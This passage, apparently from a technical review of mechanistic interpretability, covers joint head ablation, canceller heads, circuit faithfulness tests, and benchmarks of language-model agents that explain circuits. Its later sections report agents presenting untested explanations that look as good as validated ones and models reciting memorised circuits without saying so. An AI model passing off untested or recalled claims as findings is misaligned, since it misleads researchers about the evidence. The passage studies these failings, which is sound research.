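|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −4 |

Head 1 produces all of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because head 2 compensates. When removed alone, head 2 looks as useless as heads 4 and 5. Only removing heads 1 and 2 together shows how much the model depends on them.

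### Removing heads together

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* has a real example of this. The model has 128 heads and learned from children's stories, mixed with passages that give a secret code word and later ask for it. The candidates were four heads in the first layer whose outputs had become much more varied as the model learned to answer. The table gives the model's accuracy on the code word and its prediction error on ordinary stories:

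| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Error on stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four candidates | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The four separate drops in accuracy add up to 0.366, but removing the heads together lowers accuracy by 0.692, nearly twice as much. A pipeline that tested single heads and required a drop of 0.1 would have kept only head 15. Removing the matched set raised the error on stories almost as much as removing the candidates did but left accuracy on the code word intact, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

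These four heads seem to share a task, since in ordinary runs all of them attend to the code word more than any other head in the layer does. They aren't backup heads in the strict sense. A backup head does little until something else fails, like the heads that took over from the ablated name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Some researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. A pipeline can distinguish the two cases by measuring each remaining head's direct contribution to the answer before and after the ablation, because a backup head's contribution rises.

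### Heads that oppose the answer

Joint ablation has its own weakness, because heads with opposite effects can cancel each other out. Removing heads 1 and 3 from the imaginary model changes nothing, although both are active. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found the same cancellation in real models. (This is not the Wang of the indirect-object study.) A function vector is a sum of average head outputs that makes a model perform a task when inserted into another prompt.

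Wang gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one family of tasks the hidden rule compares digits, for example "A if they add up to more than 7". In the other it asks whether their sum is divisible by some number. Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads per model and task, mostly because their direct contribution to the right label depended on the labels in the examples. (The usual method for finding function-vector heads is different, so the two might select different heads.)

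To assign roles, Wang used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the first prompt's right label minus that of the other label. Inserting one head's direct contribution from the first prompt into the run on the second gives $R_h$, and the head's score is the average over pairs of

$$d_h = \frac{R_h - R_{\text{second}}}{R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{second}}}$$

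Suppose $R$ is 1.2 on the first prompt and −0.8 on the second. If inserting the head's contribution raises −0.8 to −0.4, the head has moved the model a fifth of the way towards the first prompt's answer, and $d_h$ is 0.2. If it lowers −0.8 to −1.0, $d_h$ is −0.1. When a head's score was statistically significant, Wang labelled the head a "writer" if the score was at least 0.05 and a "canceller" if it was −0.05 or below. Across the six combinations of model and task, this gave 54 writer labels and 27 canceller labels.

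Wang then fixed the labels and zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. These are the changes in the right label's advantage, in nats, with the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers:

| Rule and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, before and after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6, 61.4 |
| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6, 60.0 |
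| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8, 65.4 |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6, 59.0 |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6, 58.2 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2, 59.8 |

In the top row, a pipeline that ablated all 14 heads together would have labelled them unimportant. The signs in the other rows are just as consistent, which is good evidence for the two roles.

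The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because some of them may come from a shift towards the more common label. If Wang drew the digits and rules evenly, always giving that label would score about 61 per cent on the comparison rules and 71 per cent on the divisibility rules, and no intact model beat those scores. With mean ablation, removing the *writers* also raised accuracy on the divisibility rules, in one model from 54.6 to 63.4 per cent.

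An importance score that ignores the sign of an effect mixes writers and cancellers. In the imaginary model, heads 1 and 3 would tie at 1. Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their mean-ablation effect and looked at the top 20 for each model. On the comparison rules, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Someone who took these lists to be "the heads that do the task" would have been looking mostly at heads that oppose the right answer on the comparison rules, and mostly at heads that support it on the divisibility rules. Keeping the sign avoids this mistake and needs no extra computation, since the pipeline has already computed it.

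Whether a head helps or hurts the right answer depends on the task as well as the head. In Pythia-410M, removing the heads that act as cancellers in the comparison task lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56 nats when the model had to give antonyms, so those heads help with antonyms.

Heads that oppose the right answer can also be useful. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. They found about two dozen heads that suppress whichever label came last. Ablating these heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, but also left it biased towards the most recent one.

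### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria, which together catch most of the problems described so far. In what follows, $m(S)$ is the logit difference with every head outside $S$ ablated, $N$ is the whole model, and $C$ is the proposed circuit.

In the MIB benchmark, faithfulness is 0 if the circuit's logit difference equals the fully ablated model's and 1 if it equals the full model's.

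Completeness asks whether the circuit still behaves like the model when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, we remove $K$ from the circuit and from the model and compare the results. The circuit is complete if the largest gap is small:

$$\max_{K \subseteq C} \; \lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \rvert$$

Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing a head $v$ may have no effect while its backup is present, so we look for the subset $K$ whose removal makes the effect of $v$ largest:

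$$\max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} \; \lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$$

If this is close to zero for some head, that head doesn't belong in the circuit. These are the results for five possible circuits in the imaginary model:

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Largest completeness gap | Lowest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
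| 1, 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

All five are perfectly faithful. Heads 1, 3, 4 and 5 together score 1.00, although two of them do nothing. The whole model always scores 1.00, so a pipeline that adds heads until the score reaches 0.9 will always succeed, even if it adds irrelevant heads.

The top row is worse, because head 2 alone reproduces the model's logit difference exactly but contributes nothing in the intact model. Head 2 becomes active only because the faithfulness test ablates head 1. The completeness test exposes the mistake, because removing head 2 lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 in the circuit but leaves it at 3 in the model. Only the set of heads 1, 2 and 3 passes all three tests.

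The full tests take a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, so researchers can only try a sample or search for the worst case. Some papers also use the tests' names for simpler measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimality" for the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. A small circuit can do well on that measure and still contain irrelevant heads.

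### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Most search methods and benchmarks rely on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested how often relying on it leads to the wrong circuit, using four tasks with published circuits: indirect objects, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, Python documentation, and acronyms. They ran each of four search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method and task.

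For each pair of circuits, Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then used 100 other prompts to identify the worse circuit, which was the one whose top answer matched the intact model's less often, counting matches to the model's mistakes. On the task about years, they instead counted how often each circuit gave a valid year. They did not check which circuit was closer to the real mechanism, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering that mechanism.

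The table shows how often the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness, for three kinds of ablation. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

| Search method | Resample ablation (per cent of pairs) | Average loss in agreement (points) | Mean ablation (per cent) | Zero ablation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 1.82 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
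| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 1.96 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The losses in the third column are small. A point is one prompt in a hundred, so the order of some of these pairs might well reverse on a new set of prompts. Part of the disagreement is also unavoidable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different top answer when two answers are nearly tied. With resample ablation, then, choosing by faithfulness usually gave the better circuit, and when it didn't, the loss was usually small.

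The more serious failures came with other ablations. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues swapped some connections in the published circuits for random ones. With zero ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 53.4 per cent of pairs on the task with years, and the higher-scoring circuits gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often. But Geng and colleagues always measured answer quality with resample ablation, so these figures partly reflect disagreement between the two kinds of ablation.

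Geng and colleagues suggest that ablating everything outside a circuit gives the remaining components inputs they never normally receive, and that faithfulness favours circuits that happen to work on those inputs. They took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored the intact model's signals at some of the connections outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They allowed up to 50 combinations of connections per pair, but counted a correction only if it also held on the second set of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore the signals at about a twentieth of the places that receive them.

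A small difference in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason for a pipeline to select one circuit over another. It makes sense to keep several candidates and compare their outputs on held-out prompts under more than one kind of ablation.

### Searching for omitted heads

A circuit can be incomplete because the pipeline's score couldn't detect some heads. One way to look for them is to ablate the candidate set and score the remaining heads again. In the imaginary model, ablating head 2 has no effect at first, but after heads 1 and 3 are ablated, ablating head 2 as well lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

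A second training run in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests that a score can miss important heads. The researcher trained the same kind of model from a different random start, and this time the ranking picked two heads in layer 6 and two in layer 7. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while ablating a matched set from the same layers left it at 0.518. But the ranking selected none of the heads in the first model's circuit, which were heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer, and ablating those lowered accuracy to 0.251. The paper concludes that both models use the same four heads.

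That would be a strange coincidence, though, because heads within a layer start out interchangeable, so their numbers don't correspond between training runs, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. A more likely explanation is that this model depends on its first layer as a whole, so removing almost any four of that layer's heads would do similar damage. The reported control for this model used only heads from layers 6 and 7. A control using first-layer heads would show which explanation is right.

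Another approach is to widen the set and see how much of the effect it accounts for. Gao and Gao did this for the circuit that matches sentences to invented labels. They describe about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B, which attend from the final sentence to the labels of similar sentences and copy them. About twenty heads in the middle layers do the preparatory work of writing each sentence's class (pleasant or unpleasant, for example) into the residual stream at its label. (Gao and Gao call these heads "writers", but they have nothing to do with Wang's.)

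In one experiment they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which changed the model's preference by 7.18 nats. In another they replaced one example with a sentence of the opposite class. They then inserted activations from the changed prompt into the original one, to find out which heads carry the change:

| What they inserted, or traced | Share of the effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
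| Exchanged labels: values read by the eight most selective readers | about 30 per cent | 70 |
| Exchanged labels: all values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 | 86 | 14 |
| Changed sentence: keys read by the eight most selective readers | about 19 | 81 |
| Changed sentence: all keys at the labels in layers 21 to 29 | about 82 | 18 |
| Writing a sentence's class: the top twenty heads | 64–92 | 8–36 |
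| Change of class: everything that passes through the readers | 60 | 40 |

The eight reader heads that best match the label account for less than a third of the effect. Accounting for 86 per cent required all the values in nine layers, which serve 288 of the model's 1,152 heads, and the rest comes from outside that set. Gao and Gao also find that when the labels are ordinary words with their own meanings, the model's response to those meanings lies outside the circuit.

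None of the twenty heads that write the class carries more than 5 per cent of the effect. Ablating six that Gao and Gao had named did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. This rules out a large role for these six, but it doesn't refute the label for the whole group, because twenty heads that together carry most of an effect could easily include six whose removal has an effect too small to distinguish from noise. A pipeline would normally count this result as a failed test and drop the labels. Testing all twenty against random sets of twenty would be fairer.

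Such groups exist because no head in the circuit adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Any rule that keeps only heads with large individual effects will leave out most of the circuit.

### Different prompts, different circuits

If a search finds different circuits on different prompts, either some of the components are false positives or the circuits are different views of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using a task in which the model should copy a word. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the sixth. They made one set of prompts for each of four bands of word frequency, from common to rare, and a fifth set that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five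 sets for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. If the model used a special mechanism for rare words, circuits from the same band should overlap much more than circuits from different bands, and the connections found only for that band should help mainly with its own words. To test the second prediction, they took the core of connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose:

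| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 |

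In the largest model, two searches on words of the same frequency agreed on only 38.5 per cent of their connections, barely more than two searches on words of different frequency. About nine in ten of the connections found in only one frequency band turned up in just one of the three runs. Yet the single-band connections raised accuracy far more than random connections did, and nearly as much on other bands as on their own.

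On this evidence, the connections have a function, but the label "for rare words", which a pipeline that ran one search per band would probably have assigned, would be a false positive. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. In support, they swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the inserted vector at least 94 per cent of the time. Their tests also detected a real difference in small models that had learned two separate rules.

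In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common ones, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words are larger, which may fully explain the difference, and the pattern didn't appear in a second task on subject–verb agreement.

Interchangeable circuits may not describe the intact model equally well. In the imaginary model, head 2 alone gives the same answer as heads 1 and 3 together, but head 2 is inactive unless head 1 is ablated. A circuit's success on other prompts doesn't show whether the model normally uses that path or the ablation switched it on, so the completeness test is still necessary.

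Lists of heads are more stable than lists of connections, but head-level tests are easier to pass. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that showed the induction pattern on this task were in the core common to every condition. The core connections alone recovered only about 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components, as a test on whole heads does, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. So a high score for a set of heads is weak evidence for any particular account of how they are connected.

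A pipeline can filter out unstable connections by running the search several times on fresh prompts and keeping the connections that recur. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the core alone had lost.

### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit that recurs on every prompt may also recur on every task. Li and Subramani compared circuits in five models for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each task, they took the top 10 per cent of components on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined the circuit as the components that made the cut on at least half of the prompts. They did the same for individual MLP neurons.

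The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. RelP is a search method that works like EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a different signal.

| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median, per cent) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
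| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs are stable but almost entirely unspecific to their tasks. Ablating the addition circuit hurts performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. On most tasks, ablating these circuits still does more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and composition, so a pipeline with only that control would have accepted them.

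The search method also affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

Even when Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, this usually hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

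It is uncertain how far this applies to attention heads, because MLPs make up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One is an attention sink, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task.

Li and Subramani also suggest that reuse may be a real property of the model rather than a failure of the search. A head that finds the relevant word in any question is worth knowing about, and it is correct to say that the head is needed for addition. The false positive is calling it an "addition head". A pipeline that studies several tasks can catch this with little extra compute by ablating each task's set of heads on all the other tasks and reporting all the results.

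## Language-model agents that label and test heads

The tests so far show which heads belong in a circuit, but researchers still have to work out what each head does. That usually means studying attention patterns, guessing at a function and designing interventions to check the guess. Several teams have given this work to research agents, which are language models that choose, run and interpret experiments through software tools. Both systems described here start from a circuit that other researchers found, so their results are evidence about how well agents explain circuits, not how well they find them.

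### One circuit, step by step

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe an agent called HyVE, short for "hypothesize, validate, explain". It works through a circuit one component at a time:

1. Observe: the agent plans what to measure, writes Python code to measure it and summarises the result. It may not intervene on the model yet.
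2. Hypothesize: it states a short, testable claim about what the component does.
3. Validate: it plans an intervention such as ablation or activation patching, runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the claim. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation it returns to step 2 and proposes a new claim.
4. Classify: after dealing with every component, it gives each one a tag from a list of five and a one-sentence description. It then describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

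The agent doesn't see the list of tags until step 4, so the list can't influence its hypotheses. It gets five attempts to run code in each stage and three hypotheses per component. If it can't support any of the three, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

The paper's main example is a small model that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP in the first layer, which marks each "x", and head 1.2, which averages the marks. Miller and colleagues used the same program to compare kinds of ablation.

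HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first compared the MLP's outputs on different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart, so HyVE proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, meaning the tested model's answers changed almost as if the letters themselves had changed. HyVE correctly tagged the MLP "indicator".

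Head 1.2 gave more trouble. HyVE described it as computing the running fraction, which is right, but also as attending mainly to the "x" positions, which is wrong. The head attends equally to all positions so far, and it has to. On "c x a", equal attention gives

$$\frac{0 + 1 + 0}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the head gave "x" twice the weight of each other letter, the result would be 2/4, or 1/2, which is wrong.

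HyVE planned to test this hypothesis by replacing the head's output with its mean and checking whether the damage varied with the running fraction. Any head that supplies the fraction would pass this test, wherever it attends. The label was right about what the head writes but wrong about where it attends, and the planned test could not have caught the error. A plot of the attention weights would have shown it immediately.

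### Scores on 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, to measure how often HyVE is right. It uses 84 of the InterpBench models, each trained to follow a known program, so the role of each component can be read from the program. Most of the circuits are tiny, with about two components on average. Of the 163 components in total, only 43 are attention heads, and the other 120 are MLPs.

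The table shows the results for four underlying models. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower of their two scores counted. On a sample, these scores agreed well with two people's ratings. The last two rows show human ratings, from 0 to 2, for a sample of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
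|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Hypothesis follows from observation (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores look better than they are because a component's type narrows the choice of tags. In this benchmark, two of the five tags, "aggregator" (summarises several positions) and "router" (moves content between positions), apply only to heads, and the other three apply only to MLPs. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" (transforms each position separately) would get 104 of the 163 tags right (64 per cent) without any experiments. Qwen scored barely higher than that, and most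 of its descriptions were wrong.

The task scores are also weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit. The agent sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it has found, so it can describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood every component. The score for the component descriptions is the most informative, and the best model scored only 0.59 out of 1.

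### Where the loop fails

Forming a hypothesis was easier than the other steps. For the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 sampled hypotheses followed fully from the agent's observations. Qwen more often added unsupported details.

HyVE had trouble testing its hypotheses. For example, in a circuit that detects words typical of spam, it observed that a few neurons drove strong activations in an MLP, and proposed that the MLP finds spam by combining information from previous tokens. It then planned to patch the MLP, remove one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines information from previous tokens.

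GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude often designed incomplete tests, though its code almost always ran. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and wrong positions caused by forgetting the start token. The ratings of the plans are less certain than the other scores because the two raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

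A weak plan is more dangerous than a failed run because its test passes and the label then counts as validated. If the code never works, the agent lacks evidence for its hypothesis and should reject it. After three rejections, the component still gets a label, but a pipeline can easily mark it as unresolved. The figures for code that ran can also hide errors, since they count any code that finishes and would have counted Huang's misplaced hook as a success.

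Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its observation step and without its validation step:

| Model | Description quality: full, no observation, no validation | Correct tasks: full, no observation, no validation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.59, 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.75, 0.57, 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.83, 0.73, 0.69 |
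| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.23, 0.24 |

Validation improved the descriptions by 6 or 7 points for Claude and Gemini and by about one point for the other two, whose code failed most often. The gain for GPT-5.4 is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Validation would be worth doing even if it never changed a label, because it provides the only causal evidence for the labels.

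### What an agent does without instructions to intervene

HyVE requires the agent to attempt an intervention. To see what happens without this requirement, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code received the same information as HyVE but had no prescribed procedure.

Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still matched HyVE at describing the tasks correctly, with both scoring 0.767, but HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions.

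More than half of Claude Code's explanations were untested, but a reader could find this out only from the record of what it ran. The two agents looked equally good from their task descriptions. *The Story is Not the Science*, a 2026 paper on evaluating interpretability research, describes agents that check such reports against their code.

### Three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are small and artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Mamidanna and colleagues had found the circuit in 2025. Khan and colleagues chose ten components, worked out their roles by hand and deliberately included some that look important but aren't. They used 99 prompts that the intact model answers correctly:

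| Component | Role | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the final position | 0.19 |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 0.37 |
| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 0.75 |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for 15.3 | 0.98 alone, 0.41 together with 15.3 |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | 0.12 together with 15.3 and 15.31 |
| MLP in layer 20 | Helps with the sum but doesn't write the answer | 0.74 |
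| MLP in layer 29 | Output points towards the answer, but the model doesn't need it | 1.00 |
| MLP in layer 31 | The same | 0.99 |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | The same | 1.00 for each |

Head 28.18 is typical of the misleading heads. When Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to its output, the right answer was among the top three tokens on 45 per cent of prompts. But the head attends mostly to the start token and little to the three numbers, and removing it does not hurt performance.

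Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Underlying model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1 is an example of the loop working as intended. Because the head attends to the third number, Claude first proposed that the head is the main route for that number and predicted that removing it would lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't change. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, and found the extra damage it had predicted.

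Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the addition circuit's ten components wrong. According to Khan and colleagues, it often treated attention patterns or logit-lens results as proof that a component causes the answer. It had little chance to make this mistake on the benchmark, because every component listed there does contribute. HyVE's standard instructions state that the listed components are causally relevant to the task. If Khan and colleagues kept that sentence for the addition circuit, they misinformed the agent about four of the ten components. A pipeline that gives an agent a set of components to test should describe them as candidates and include a few known decoys.

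The circuit was published after the three models' reported training cut-offs, so their good results are unlikely to come from recall. Recall will be harder to rule out for later models, because the reference roles are now public on Hugging Face.

### Replicating six published circuits

Most circuits in ordinary models have no known program to compare with, so an obvious alternative is to see whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published analyses:

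| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| An end year after a start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| The colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

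The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and can use the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes several competing hypotheses and chooses experiments to decide between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. A separate prompt then groups the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

For head 9.9 in the indirect-object circuit, the agent found that the head attends to the recipient's name and promotes it. It then tested the head on new sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published label, "name mover". But the agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the name's identity, because patching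 it didn't transfer particular names. Wang and colleagues had found, however, that the head's OV circuit copies names reliably. Other heads may have hidden the effect of patching this one.

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by asking GPT-5 to match each description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. A description can be closest to the right published one even if it contains a false claim. They also scored the groups of components. By these measures, the agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely.

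They also tested a much simpler system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed batch of results, including some from patching with ten randomly chosen prompts, and wrote a description in a single pass. This did about as well as the agent, although it couldn't run follow-up experiments.

The extra experiments may have added nothing, but the scoring is also too coarse to show much. In the task with years, the two published groups are the heads and the MLPs, so a system could match each component to its group by knowing only which kind of component it is. In the task with boxes, 40 of the 64 entries belong to one group, so a system that always gave that group's description would score 62.5 per cent.

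*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports the opposite result for features and neurons. The agent revises a single-pass description up to four times. One of the revisions scored better than the original for about 79 per cent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini.

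These figures are less impressive given the number of attempts. If the original and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble each other, which lowers that chance rate, so refinement may still help. But a fair comparison would set the original against only the final revision. More generally, Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, have brought agents no clear gains.

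### Recall, guesswork and doubtful labels

Even a perfect match with the published labels would be weak evidence that an agent can analyse a circuit, most obviously because the underlying model may have memorised the published account, as GPT-5 had for the indirect-object circuit. Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised it even better. When Haklay and colleagues prompted it about the circuit without letting it run anything, it gave the correct layer and number for all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. It also listed the three duplicate-token heads, along with two that don't belong.

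This kind of recall is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. In one exception, the single-pass system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. A high error rate didn't rule out recall either, since both systems made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could largely recite.

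A model can also guess. Claude said it didn't know the published circuit for the task with boxes, but still proposed that early heads link each object to its box and that late heads attend from the final position to the right object and copy it. This roughly matches the published account. Such a task has few sensible solutions, so a description at this level of detail can be right without any experiments. To measure this, a researcher could ask the model to label every component without seeing any results, then score these guesses with the same judge. Haklay and colleagues quote such guesses but do not report a score for them.

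Finally, the published labels may be wrong. The labels of head 2.6 in Pythia-160M and of several "value fetcher" heads in the task with boxes are doubtful. The 40 value fetchers are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples, and only 12 gave their highest attention to the right object at least half the time. Head 14.13 did so in 2 per cent of cases. For head 24.5, the logit lens gave the highest probability to a wrong object from the prompt in 66 per cent of cases.

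The label could still be true of the group, since forty heads can jointly favour the right object even if many of them are unreliable. But an agent that describes head 24.5 accurately would lose marks. Scoring agents on replication therefore rewards recall and can penalise accuracy. Khan and colleagues avoid both problems by using models whose programs are known, and they left out the two indirect-object tasks in InterpBench for this reason.

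### Adding noise to the results

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was merely reciting the indirect-object circuit by corrupting the results that its tools returned. If the agent ignores its experiments, corrupting them should make little difference. For each result, they shuffled the values at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

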